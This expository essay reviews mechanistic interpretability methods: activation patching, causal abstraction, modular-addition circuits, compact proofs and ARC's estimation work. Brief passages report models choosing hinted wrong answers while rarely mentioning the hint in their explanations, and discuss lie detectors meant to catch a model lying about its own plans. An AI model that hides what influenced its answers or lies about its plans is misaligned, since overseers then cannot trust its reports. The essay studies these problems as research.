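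The model normally favors "Mary" over "John" by about 3.5 points on average, which makes "Mary" roughly 33 times as likely (e³·⁵ ≈ 33). A patch that reduces a lead of 3.5 to 1.75 removes 50% of it, and a figure above 100% means that the model now favors "John". Patching the whole list after layer 8 removed 123.6% of the lead on average and made the model prefer "John" in 54.8% of cases. So something in that list strongly affects which name the model gives on these sentences.

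### What a patch leaves open

Even a perfectly executed patch leaves several things untested:

- The choice of variables. Researchers can patch a layer, a head, a single number or a direction, which is a weighted combination of many numbers. Nothing in the program labels any of these "position of the repeated name".
- The choice of baseline. To "remove" a head, one researcher may set its output to zero, while another uses its average or copies it from another sentence. These are different treatments and can have different effects.
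- Unnatural internal states. A patched run mixes numbers from two sentences, perhaps in a combination that no real sentence produces. Later layers may respond in ways that play no part in ordinary runs.
- Averaging over prompts. If a patch removes half of Mary's lead on average, it may remove half on every sentence, or all of it on half of them. Researchers can check this in their own data, but not on prompts they never tried.
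- Completeness. If patching one head changes the answer, other heads may also be able to change it.

What a patch shows also depends on its direction. Suppose researchers spoil a sentence so that the model fails, then restore one head's activations from the intact sentence. If the right answer returns, restoring that head was enough. To find out whether the model needs the head, they have to copy its activations from the spoiled sentence into the intact run. Joshi and colleagues endorse earlier advice to run both tests. Even together, the tests show only what the head does relative to the particular spoiled sentence used as a baseline.

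### A misleading direction

Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can work by creating a route from input to output that the model doesn't normally use. They illustrated this with a network that has one input, three hidden units and one output. The first and third units copy the input, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals the input. The first unit isn't connected to the output.

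Suppose the target input is 2 and the donor input is 6. Patching the third unit changes the output to 6, as it should, because that unit carries the signal. Patching either of the others alone does nothing. But somebody could also patch the *sum* of the first two units, leaving the difference between them unchanged:

| | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target run | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
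| Donor run | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Target with third unit patched | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Target with sum of first two patched | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

In the last row, the first two units must sum to 6 and still differ by 2, so they become 4 and 2. This activates the second unit, which then changes the output. The patch is as successful as the correct one when judged only by the output.

Makelov and colleagues then found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The MLP in layer 8 expands each word's list to 3,072 numbers and then compresses it back to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the larger space can't affect the MLP's output. Wang's group had found that this MLP contributed little to the task. Makelov's group used an automatic search to find the direction in the MLP whose patch best switched the names, and compared it with a direction in the running list.

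| What they patched | Share of Mary's lead removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole running list after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Best direction in that list | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that the name-copying heads don't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

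Patching a single direction in the MLP removed almost half of Mary's lead, although patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. Most of the effect vanished when the researchers removed a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. They also found a stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The direction in the running list passed the same checks, so patching along a direction can also identify what the model uses.

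The MLP may contain two position signals that cancel, like the contraceptive pill's two effects on thrombosis. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because they expect to find such directions in every MLP between two communicating parts of a model. They admit that the distinction is artificial in their three-unit example, since a change of coordinates would make the misleading direction look like the real one and vice versa, so the GPT-2 result is the more important evidence. The 46.7% is a real effect of the patch, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction.

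### Layers that compensate

A patch can also have little effect on the output even though the patched part matters. McGrath and colleagues studied a language model with 7 billion weights, built and trained like DeepMind's Chinchilla models. They used 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts and measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's preferred word. They used 15 replacements because the results varied widely between them.

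Replacing an attention layer's output often made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the top-scoring word, lowered it less when an earlier layer no longer raised it. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. For example, if a layer normally added 4 points, replacing its output would lower the final score by only about 1.2.

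The compensation was regular. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the layer's direct contribution accounted for 92% of the variation in the response. Almost all of the response at that layer came from a reduction in the MLPs' opposing effect, so it wasn't mainly one component taking over another's function.

Later layers can compensate for a deleted layer, as the backup pump does in the water tank. Researchers can measure the layer's direct effect by holding the later layers at their original values, without first guessing which one is the backup. Letting the later layers respond gives the total effect, which an engineer needs if she wants to know what will happen when she deletes the layer. To learn what the layer contributed to an ordinary answer, she needs its direct effect and whatever it contributed through other layers.

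Nobody knew why the compensation happened. Wang's group had seen something similar in GPT-2 Small and suspected dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as the general explanation because their model had been trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) continued research on the subject.

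### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that produces some behaviour by itself. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests pick out just one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute xor, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit.

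Researchers found 85 circuits that computed xor perfectly when they deleted everything else. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

One unit can have several interpretations. Suppose a hidden unit adds the two inputs, so that its value is 0, 1 or 2. It can be described as an "or" gate if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and as an "and" gate if only 2 does. Both descriptions fit every input.

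Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms for xor and searching the network for units that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed, in 159 different placements, even though the test included interventions on those steps.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

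These networks are much smaller than a language model, and the researchers had to look for logic gates because those could all be listed. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, though those layers contained only ten units. There may be fewer rival explanations of a language model, because it has to do thousands of tasks with the same weights, but nobody has shown that there is only one.

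Some of the rival explanations may also be compatible. If a network has two complete routes from input to output, two circuits can each be sufficient alone, just as a person can live with either kidney. The problem arises when someone describes one of the circuits as the only mechanism.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued similarly in a 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues that a direction found by automatic search is still useful if patching it predictably changes the output. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a way to control a model, but not as a way to learn how the model works when nobody is patching it.

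### Matching a network to a simpler model

Causal abstraction is a stricter way to test an explanation. A researcher writes down a simple causal model and checks whether interventions on it have the same results as the matching interventions on the network. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave a general definition in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the idea for neural networks.

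Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two to get a subtotal, S, and then adds the third. She runs it on 1, 2, 3 and on 10, 20, 30. In a simple model of her hypothesis, copying S from the second run into the first gives 30 + 3 = 33. She then makes the same swap in the network, copying the activations that she thinks hold S from the second run into the first. If the network also outputs 33, it agrees with the simple model on that swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which they agree.

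This is a good test because the network would never answer 33 to the input 1, 2, 3 by itself. But she has to say where S is, and it may be spread across many activations. Researchers therefore use a map that rearranges a layer's activations into new variables. They swap one of these variables and then reverse the map to get ordinary activations.

Most researchers use only linear maps, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of activations, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any map is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm with the same inputs and outputs.

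Roughly, this happens because the map can do the addition itself. If each input produces a different pattern of activations, a complicated enough map can recover the original three numbers from the pattern and add the first two. After the swap, it can produce whatever activations make the later layers output 33. The test would then show that the map can add, without showing anything about how the network does it.

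Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with the task of naming the indirect object. With flexible maps, they reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. They also found near-perfect matches for trained models too small to do the task. As a larger model trained, however, simpler maps became sufficient. This suggests that the complexity of the map is evidence, though Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh it against accuracy.

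Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that there was no known case of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although researchers had found such representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The assumption is therefore reasonable for language models, but researchers who mostly search with linear tools are unlikely to find exceptions. Linear maps aren't always safe either, since the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP came from a linear search.

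### Do papers state their assumptions?

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether researchers state the assumptions their causal claims depend on. Two people coded 30 papers that use methods such as patching and causal abstraction, and found no dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of them.

This figure is weaker than it sounds. The coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, and an abstract is unlikely to show whether the main text has a section on assumptions. Lin and Liu also chose the papers deliberately rather than at random. In a smaller audit of ten papers, also hand-picked, a single coder searched the main texts. None of the ten had a dedicated section, but six discussed some of their assumptions, which may matter more than having a separate section.

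In the larger audit, Lin and Liu also counted 19 or 26 papers, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the coders, that used a good test score to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would connect the two. On a strict count, only two of the seven papers on activation patching did this, compared with all six on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting activations into more interpretable parts. Lin and Liu suggest that earlier warnings about misleading patches had made activation patching researchers more careful.

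Joshi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence, for example because a paper called something "the circuit" after showing only that it was *a* circuit. They add that such wording is sometimes just a habit of the field.

Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions were false. Authors could do this without adopting any particular theory of causation, but the list is only useful if people can find out when an assumption is false.

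### Error bounds and scrambled labels

Researchers who report an average effect over a few hundred prompts also need to say how uncertain it is. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that they first specify which prompts and interventions the average covers. For activation patching, the score is the share of the intact sentence's result that a patch restores in a spoiled one:

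Recovery = (patched − spoiled) ÷ (intact − spoiled)

If Mary's lead is 3.5 in the intact sentence, −0.5 in the spoiled one and 3.1 after the patch, recovery is 3.6 ÷ 4, or 90%. Scores below 0 or above 1 count as 0 or 1. For any average of scores between 0 and 1, a standard formula gives the number of randomly sampled runs, n, that guarantees a margin of error of ε with probability 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ 2ε²

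For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, this requires 738 runs. The guarantee fails if researchers check the results as they arrive and stop when the results look good, as many do. Asiaee therefore uses bounds that remain valid however often researchers check. With the more efficient version, about 100 to 120 runs were enough to establish that each of five circuits in GPT-2 Small recovered at least 90% of the intact result on average.

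The smallest of these circuits had 3 heads and the largest had 13, but their estimated recoveries were almost the same, at 96.4% and 97.2%. The scores are precise, but they aren't enough to determine whether the other ten heads belong to the mechanism.

The choice of interventions can matter far more than sampling error. Asiaee took a network that reads handwritten digits and removed half of the 512 units in one layer. To compare the smaller network with the original, he swapped some of the remaining units' values between images in both networks. The two networks gave the same answer 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Asiaee says his method deals with estimation and can't establish whether an explanation has captured the right causal structure.

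In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes a test that bears more directly on that problem. He gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. This hint raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models rarely mentioned the hint when asked to explain their answers. He wanted to know whether it still affected the computation that produced the explanation.

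In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations that predicted very accurately which option the hint had named. Editing the activations along this direction changed the model's tendency to name that option in its explanation more than editing them along a random direction did. He then scrambled the labels that matched hints to questions and used the same procedure to find a new direction. Although the scrambled labels were meaningless, the new direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

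He therefore counts only the excess over such a control as evidence about the hint. None of the positive results in the three main models passed this test. He concludes that the hint's influence on the explanations is "not established", rather than absent, because it might work through a part of the network or a kind of representation that he didn't test.

A fourth model passed on one measure. But the edits along the real direction and the control direction differed in size, so a larger edit might account for the larger effect. Changing the hint also changed whether the hint agreed with the answer the model had to explain, and the model may have been responding to that agreement.

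## Explaining learned models by more than intervention effects

Patching shows how a network's output changes when researchers change its activations. They can also read all the weights and, if the network is small enough, try to work out what it does from those alone, as an engineer might work out a circuit's function from its wiring diagram.

### Reading an algorithm from the weights

The best-known attempt concerns modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

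They found that the network places each number on several circles and adds two numbers by combining their angles. It then scores each possible answer, c, to the sum a + b by adding up waves of the form:

cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

The number k is the wave's frequency. Every wave reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, where a + b − c is either 0 or 113. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 50 + 80, which is 130 and so wraps round to 17, the scores would be as follows if all five waves counted equally:

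| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The wave with frequency 14 hardly separates 17 from 25, but the five together separate them easily.

The weights fit this description closely. The matrix that turns the 512 hidden units into scores could have up to 113 independent directions, but ten of them, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, account for almost all of it. In 433 of the hidden units, a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation. Interventions also supported the description. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, and removing everything else made it slightly better.

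An intervention alone would show that frequency 35 matters. The derivation also shows that it matters because, without it, 25 would be harder to tell from 17. But the derivation assumes that waves are the right way to describe the weights.

Networks that multiply show how much this choice matters. Earlier researchers found that such networks seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a more complicated algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent complexity to the analysis, which used waves suited to addition. On a clock with 7 hours, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so we can multiply by adding exponents. For example, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so 4 × 5 is 3⁹, which equals 3³, or 6, because 3⁶ is 1. When the researchers described the numbers by their exponents, they found that the network used only a few frequencies, as in addition.

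### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks and concluded that some of them add in another way. Networks using what they call the Clock algorithm add the two numbers' angles. Those using the Pizza algorithm find the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and work out which "slice" it is in. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because the point halfway between them is always the centre. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same halfway point as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. A network can get around this by using several circles.

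Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention heads to one whose heads gave every position the same fixed weight. When they isolated single circles in the second network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disagree that there are two algorithms. They examined the values entering the hidden layer in the trained networks that Zhong's group had published. If attention had already added the angles, these values should lie on a circle. In both networks they filled a disc, as expected under the Pizza algorithm. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. If so, one of the main steps in the 2023 description was wrong, even though its authors could read every weight.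 The frequencies in that description were right. The two networks may also still differ in other respects, because Zhong's group found real differences between their outputs.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) suggests that all these networks follow a single, more abstract procedure. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in every set. In the table above, frequency 14 leaves both 17 and 25 as candidates, and frequency 35 rules out 25. The paper compares the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search in the same order but store their lists differently. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is. Anyone with the weights can still check whether the values form a circle or a disc, since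 that doesn't depend on the level of detail.

### Computing every answer

A patient person could also derive the network's behaviour by working through the weights for each of the 12,769 sums. The result would be perfectly accurate, but it wouldn't explain how the network adds, just as deriving the flagpole's height from its shadow doesn't explain the height. Real research can have the same fault. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticises both Nanda's and Zhong's groups for describing the network's layer of hidden units by evaluating it on every possible input. It calls this a "null interpretation" that gives no understanding of how the layer works.

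Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose measuring understanding of a model by the length of a proof about its performance. They trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with 16,777,216 possible sequences. They worked out from one network's weights that it gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so a number gets about 40 times as much attention as one that is 3 smaller.

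They then used this description to prove that the networks must be right at least a certain share of the time. For example, they proved that if a network is right on some simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also be right on sequences that mix them. These are averages over the 151 networks:

| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
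| Check only the simpler sequences | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group and assume the worst about them | About 2 million | 70.2% |

This is a good answer to the objection. Running the network on every sequence gives the longest proof, and nobody can shorten it without relying on some regularity in the weights. The guarantee also covers every input, unlike an average over sampled prompts. But a good proof has to be tight as well as short, because the shortest proof shows only that accuracy is at least 0%. There is no obvious rule for how many more operations to accept for a bound that is one percentage point tighter. A proof about accuracy also needn't explain why the network makes the mistakes it does.

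Small irregularities in the weights mostly have little effect when the model runs, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. Over several steps, this allowance can grow until the guarantee is useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

Some recent theoretical work also treats explanation as a balance between accuracy and simplicity. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) applies philosophers' ideas about what makes an explanation good to neural networks, and recommends compact proofs because they test for both accuracy and simplicity. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) measures how faithful and how complex a description is, and derives a condition under which compressing the description also makes it more concise for people.

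These proposals rightly reject a list of every output as an explanation. But a description's simplicity depends on the terms used to write it, as the networks that multiply numbers show. A fair measure would have to count the complexity of translating numbers into exponents as part of the explanation. Otherwise a researcher could hide all the complexity in the translation, as happens when flexible maps match an untrained network to any algorithm.

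### How large a network anyone has explained

Researchers have extended compact proofs to modular addition and similar tasks. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to using them on larger models is that the proofs are hard to write, and people have so far written them by hand.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a stricter standard. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks that ARC published in 2026, explaining a network means estimating its performance by deduction from its weights. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

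ARC's smallest example has 10 parameters and finds the second-largest of two numbers. From the weights, the researchers calculated that it should make about one mistake in 13,000 runs, very close to the measured rate. Estimating this rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. They think they "more-or-less" fully understand a network with 32 parameters, which finds the second-largest of three numbers.

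They have not managed this for a network with 432 parameters, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden units do. One, for example, roughly tracks the largest number before the latest one. They used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's units to those in their own, so they still didn't know how the trained network does the task. They also couldn't estimate its accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by sampling.

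The network that Nanda and colleagues described has about 225,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes. It is far larger than anything ARC says it understands, but its weights are unusually regular, and the researchers didn't have to predict its error rate without running it.

ARC has done better with untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate the average output of a network with random weights without running it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy using less than a hundredth of the computation. But a random network has no learned skill to explain, and the method relies on the weights being random. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained networks with two layers.

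Researchers are much further from explaining language models this way. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano, observes that anyone can run GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, to find out how often it solves a certain kind of maths problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works. Christiano thinks explanations that would allow such predictions exist for all computations, but he gives less than even odds that finding one for a neural network is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary.

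Even if ARC succeeded, people might not understand the result. ARC wants an algorithm to produce the estimates, and says that its approach is perhaps not "interpretability". A long automatic calculation could correctly predict how often a model fails without helping anyone understand how the model works.

### How training produced the structure

We can also ask why a network has its structure. Nanda and colleagues' network learned its training sums quickly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking".

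To find out what had happened, they went back through the training and measured how well the network did with only its five final frequencies, and how well it did on the training sums without them. They describe three phases:

- For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums and made no use of the five frequencies.
- Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it came to depend on them more and more, although its accuracy barely changed.
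- Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, it lost what it had memorised, and its accuracy on new sums jumped.

They attribute the change to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. Adding with waves takes smaller weights than memorising, so weight decay favours it. The change never happened in their networks without weight decay or something similar. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also describes a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and assumes that no other circuits matter much for this task.

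This history explains why the network adds with waves instead of storing a table of sums, much as natural selection explains why animals have hearts. The history doesn't explain how the network gets 17 from 50 + 80. If someone copied the finished weights into a new network, the copy would add the same way without any training.

The history also depends on having read the weights correctly, because the researchers used the finished network's frequencies to track its progress. They couldn't predict when the jump would happen, but they can rerun the training under different conditions, which biologists can't do with the evolution of the heart. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) predicted that a network would skip the long memorising phase if its design left less room for memorising. The redesigned networks did generalise sooner on addition.

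Training history might also eventually help explain what a network does. ARC researchers hope to detect each piece of structure as training adds it, and to use those structures to estimate the finished model's behaviour. If this works, a record of when a structure appeared would help them find it.

### Predicting before looking

An explanation can fit one network because someone adjusted it to fit. Predicting something about a new network or untried inputs is a harder test.

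*The Clock and the Pizza* predicts that a network using the Pizza algorithm with only one circle should fail on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite each other on that circle. Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from each of two networks. The supposed Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. Ordinary tests couldn't have shown this, because both networks add correctly when intact.

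McCracken and colleagues made a prediction about networks of many sizes. They proved that a number of randomly chosen frequencies, m, is enough to keep the right answer's score clearly ahead of all the others if:

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) ÷ (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here n is the number of hours on the clock, ρ is the required probability of success, and δ sets how far ahead the right answer must be. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, a clock with 113 hours needs six frequencies, and one with 11,300 hours needs only nine. They therefore expected the number of frequencies in trained networks to grow with the logarithm of n, and it did in several kinds of network.

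The theorem shows how many frequencies are enough, but not that trained networks will use only that many, so the experiments could have come out otherwise. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned representation of the numbers are an exception, because they use every available frequency, all 56 of them when there are 113 hours.

Other predictions have failed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended Nanda's algorithm to related tasks, such as combining two reorderings of a list. McCracken and colleagues report that another group later analyzed networks trained on that task under the same conditions and found that they worked differently. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) did find waves and the same trigonometric rules in a network that adds by generating images, which is some evidence that the description of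 modular addition applies to more than one network design.

A successful prediction supports one explanation over another only if the two predict different things. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both imply that an intact network will answer 17 to 50 + 80, so that answer doesn't support either over the other.

### Pragmatic interpretability

In 2025, Neel Nanda, who had done most of the work of reverse-engineering the modular addition network, co-wrote an argument for a more "pragmatic" approach. It proposed that researchers choose measurable tasks that stand in for their ultimate goals, such as catching a model that lies, and judge a method by how well it does on those tasks, whether or not they can explain how the model works.

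There is a good case for judging methods by their practical use. A method can score well on internal measures and still reveal little about what a model has learned, but if it is tested on catching lies, it can clearly fail. Partial knowledge of how a model works internally has already been useful. Joshi and colleagues mention concepts taken from a chess program that helped grandmasters play better, and directions in a language model's activations that make it refuse requests. Doctors used aspirin for decades without knowing how it works. And if ARC can't fully explain 432 parameters, people who need to make a language model safer this year can't wait for a complete explanation.

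Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task doesn't show when that success will carry over to other tasks. Suppose researchers train a lie detector on a model's activations using false statements about geography. The detector might respond to lying, or only to place names that don't belong together. In either case it would do well on more geography, but it would catch a lie about the model's own plans only if it responds to lying. Joshi and colleagues cite real failures of this kind, such as detectors that stop working on unfamiliar inputs and edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when somebody rephrases the question.

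Their worry is justified. They want researchers to state the conditions under which a method is guaranteed to find the right internal variable, but someone still has to check that those conditions hold wherever people use the model. A pragmatist can also test the detector on lies about medicine, money and the model's own plans. Each test would rule out some of the ways the detector might be working, just as trials in new places show where a drug helps.

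Testing is much less effective at finding rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 100 million conversations, a million test conversations will probably miss it. For random networks, ARC sometimes estimated the probability of rare events to within 30%, even when the events were a hundred times too rare to detect by sampling with similar computation. Nobody can yet do this for a trained language model.
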